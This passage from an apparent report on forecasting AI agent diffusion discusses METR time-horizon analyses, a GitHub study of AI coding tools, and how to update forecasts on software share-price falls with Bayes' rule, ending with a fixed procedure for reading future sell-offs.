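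Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks a computer can check, but did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Much office work is closer to designing an evaluation than to passing an automatic test, so time horizons probably overstate how ready agents are for it.

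Two reanalyses help with reading METR's time horizon chart. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that varying the assumptions about how long people take changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves, however, could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress at one doubling every four months. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's score.

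#### From code to shipped software

Demirer and colleagues found the gap between commits and releases with every kind of AI coding tool. They studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, then compared the two groups 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

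| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +26% | +20% |
| Claude Code alone | +981% | +199% | +49% | +29% |

Agents could be writing wordier code, which would inflate the first column, but that doesn't explain a rise in commits or releases. The same comparison on two tools without AI, GitHub Pro and Docker, also showed much smaller effects.

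App stores show the same pattern on a larger scale. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but a growing share of them had almost no users.

To estimate how much software agents add to the economy, a forecaster should therefore start from releases or usage, not lines of code. The gap between code written and software released may not be permanent. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use, where finding users is less of a problem. Agents are also starting to do later stages of the work. Unsupervised agents increased commits by only 34% but increased pull requests, the finished changes that developers submit for review, by 72%. If agents also take over more of the reviewing, releases could start to catch up with the growth in code.

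### How far should a fall in share prices move a forecast?

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update a belief on new evidence. Suppose the forecaster has given probabilities to agents spreading fast, at a medium speed or slowly, and software shares then fall 10% in a quarter. The forecaster multiplies the probability of each speed by the chance of such a fall if agents spread at that speed, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

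| Diffusion | Probability before | Chance of a 10% fall | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 34% |
| Medium | 50% | 22% | 11.0% | 49% |
| Slow | 25% | 15% | 3.75% | 17% |
| Total | 100% | | 22.25% | 100% |

A 10% fall would dominate the financial news, but it raises the probability of fast diffusion by only nine percentage points, because such falls are fairly common even when agents spread slowly. Only the ratios between the chances matter, so 60%, 44% and 30% would give the same result.

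#### Choosing the chances

A forecaster has no record of how often software shares fell in past cases of fast agent diffusion, so the probabilities have to come from assumptions. Suppose quarterly returns on a basket of software shares are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15%. Investors don't know how fast agents will spread, so slow diffusion would surprise them and raise the average return, while fast diffusion would lower it. If the average is 5.5% under slow diffusion, 1.6% under medium and −2.1% under fast, the chances of a fall of at least 10% are 15%, 22% and 30%, as in the table.

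Writing down the assumptions makes them easier to dispute. The 7.6-point gap between the fast and slow averages is a guess about how badly agents would hurt vendors. A forecaster who expects vendors to earn as much from agents as they lose would set all three averages equal, so the fall would not change the forecast.

Under the same assumptions, a fall of at least 25%, as happened to software shares in early 2026, would raise the probability of fast diffusion to 39%. Even 39% is probably too high, because share prices fall sharply for reasons unrelated to agents more often than a bell curve implies.

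A quarter without a 10% fall is also evidence. The chances of such a quarter are 70%, 78% and 85% in the three scenarios, ordered from fastest to slowest diffusion, so after one the scenarios' probabilities become 23%, 50% and 27%. A forecaster who updates only after falls will drift towards expecting fast diffusion, however fast agents are actually spreading.

#### Two signals from one piece of news

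Suppose shares in data companies also fall 10% in the same quarter. Applying the same chances again would raise the probability of fast diffusion to 43%. This is wrong if one release caused both falls, since the second fall was then likely at any speed of diffusion. The second update should instead use the chance that data shares would fall given that software shares had already fallen. If that chance is 85%, 82% and 78% for the three speeds of diffusion, their probabilities become 35%, 49% and 16%, almost the same as after the first update.

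The same discount applies to newspaper stories about the fall, analysts' notes written after it, and the benchmark scores of the model whose release triggered it. If the forecaster has already updated on the scores, the fall is new evidence only to the extent that it was more or less likely than the scores implied.

An indicator with a different cause deserves much more weight. Suppose the Census share comes in two points above what firms had expected, and the forecaster thinks the chance of this was 50% under fast diffusion, 30% under medium and 15% under slow. This would raise the probability of fast diffusion from 34%, its level after the update on software shares, to 49%. Survey data separate the possibilities better than share prices do because they measure adoption itself, while share prices reflect how investors expect adoption to affect profits. There was no such surprise in the first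 half of 2026, when adoption was close to what firms had predicted.

### How well have forecasters done?

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

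| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's score for FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters' 80% time horizon on METR's tasks | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters' share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters' combined revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

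Forecasts have not always been too low. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue across the leading developers at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for benchmark scores at the end of 2025 was close on most tests. On FrontierMath, it was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was about 20 points too low. But underestimates returned in 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that its author's mid-January forecast of METR's 50% time horizon already looked too low by early March.

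Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. The biggest errors were about what AI can do. A forecaster who corrects for those errors by moving every date earlier, including the date when agents will do a large part of office work, may overcorrect.

#### Would share prices have helped?

Nobody seems to have tested whether following share prices would have improved forecasts. The fall in software shares in February 2026 would have led forecasters to expect faster progress, which was the right direction for revenue and time horizons. But the shares recovered by October, which would have led forecasters to expect slower progress again while models were solving the last of FrontierMath's problems and agent use was still climbing.

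Researchers could run the test with existing data. They would take dated forecasts of AI revenue and adoption, adjust each one by a fixed amount for the return on a basket of software stocks over the previous three months, and check whether the errors shrank. They would need to choose the adjustment using one set of forecasts and test it on another, since some adjustment will always improve the forecasts it was fitted to. Because there have been so few independent sell-offs, a clear answer could take years.

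### A procedure to fix in advance

Forecasters can avoid most of the mistakes in press accounts of the February falls by deciding how to read the next fall before it happens.

1. **Define the forecast.** "Fast diffusion" needs a number and a date. The Census share covers every kind of AI, so it is only a stand-in for agents, but it is public and frequent. At its pace since November 2025, it would reach about 33% in November 2027. A forecaster could call anything above 38% fast and anything below 29% slow, using an average of six surveys to smooth out noise.
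2. **List the releases.** A fixed rule, as in a good event study, should cover agent products as well as new models.
3. **Choose two baskets of shares.** One holds vendors whose products agents might replace, and the other holds firms that could use agents to save labour and don't sell AI. The forecaster ranks firms for both baskets using data from before the release, as Borri and colleagues did with their betas.
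4. **Wait before scoring.** The forecaster records each basket's return relative to the market after five trading days, but changes the forecast only after 60. By then some overreactions will have reversed, and most companies will have published results. Waiting gives up much of the speed that makes prices attractive, so a forecaster who needs an answer sooner should make a smaller change and mark it as provisional.
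5. **Check profit forecasts.** The forecaster notes whether analysts have cut their forecasts for the vendors, which helps to separate fears of early losses from fears of later ones.
6. **Write down what would change the forecast.** This means choosing the chances for Bayes' rule before the release, for a quiet quarter as well as for a fall.

The two baskets help distinguish between causes that look the same in an index of software shares:

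| Vendors after 60 days | Adopters after 60 days | Likely explanation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Up | Agents are replacing products and saving labour | Faster |
| Down | Flat | Rivals are taking vendors' customers, or adopters are passing on their savings | Slightly faster |
| Down | Down | Other bad news, or a general fear of AI | None |
| Flat or up | Up | Adopters are saving labour, and vendors can charge for agents | Faster |
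| Flat | Flat | Investors expected the release, or thought it unimportant | Slightly slower, if at all |

A list of sell-offs would never include the case in the fourth row, although that case may be the best news about agents that a forecaster could get from share prices.

After three years, a log kept this way would cover 12 quarters. The forecaster could then count, rather than guess, how often the Census share beat firms' own expectations after vendors' stock prices fell, and how often it did so after a quiet quarter. If the two rates are about equal, the forecaster should stop updating on falls in stock prices.
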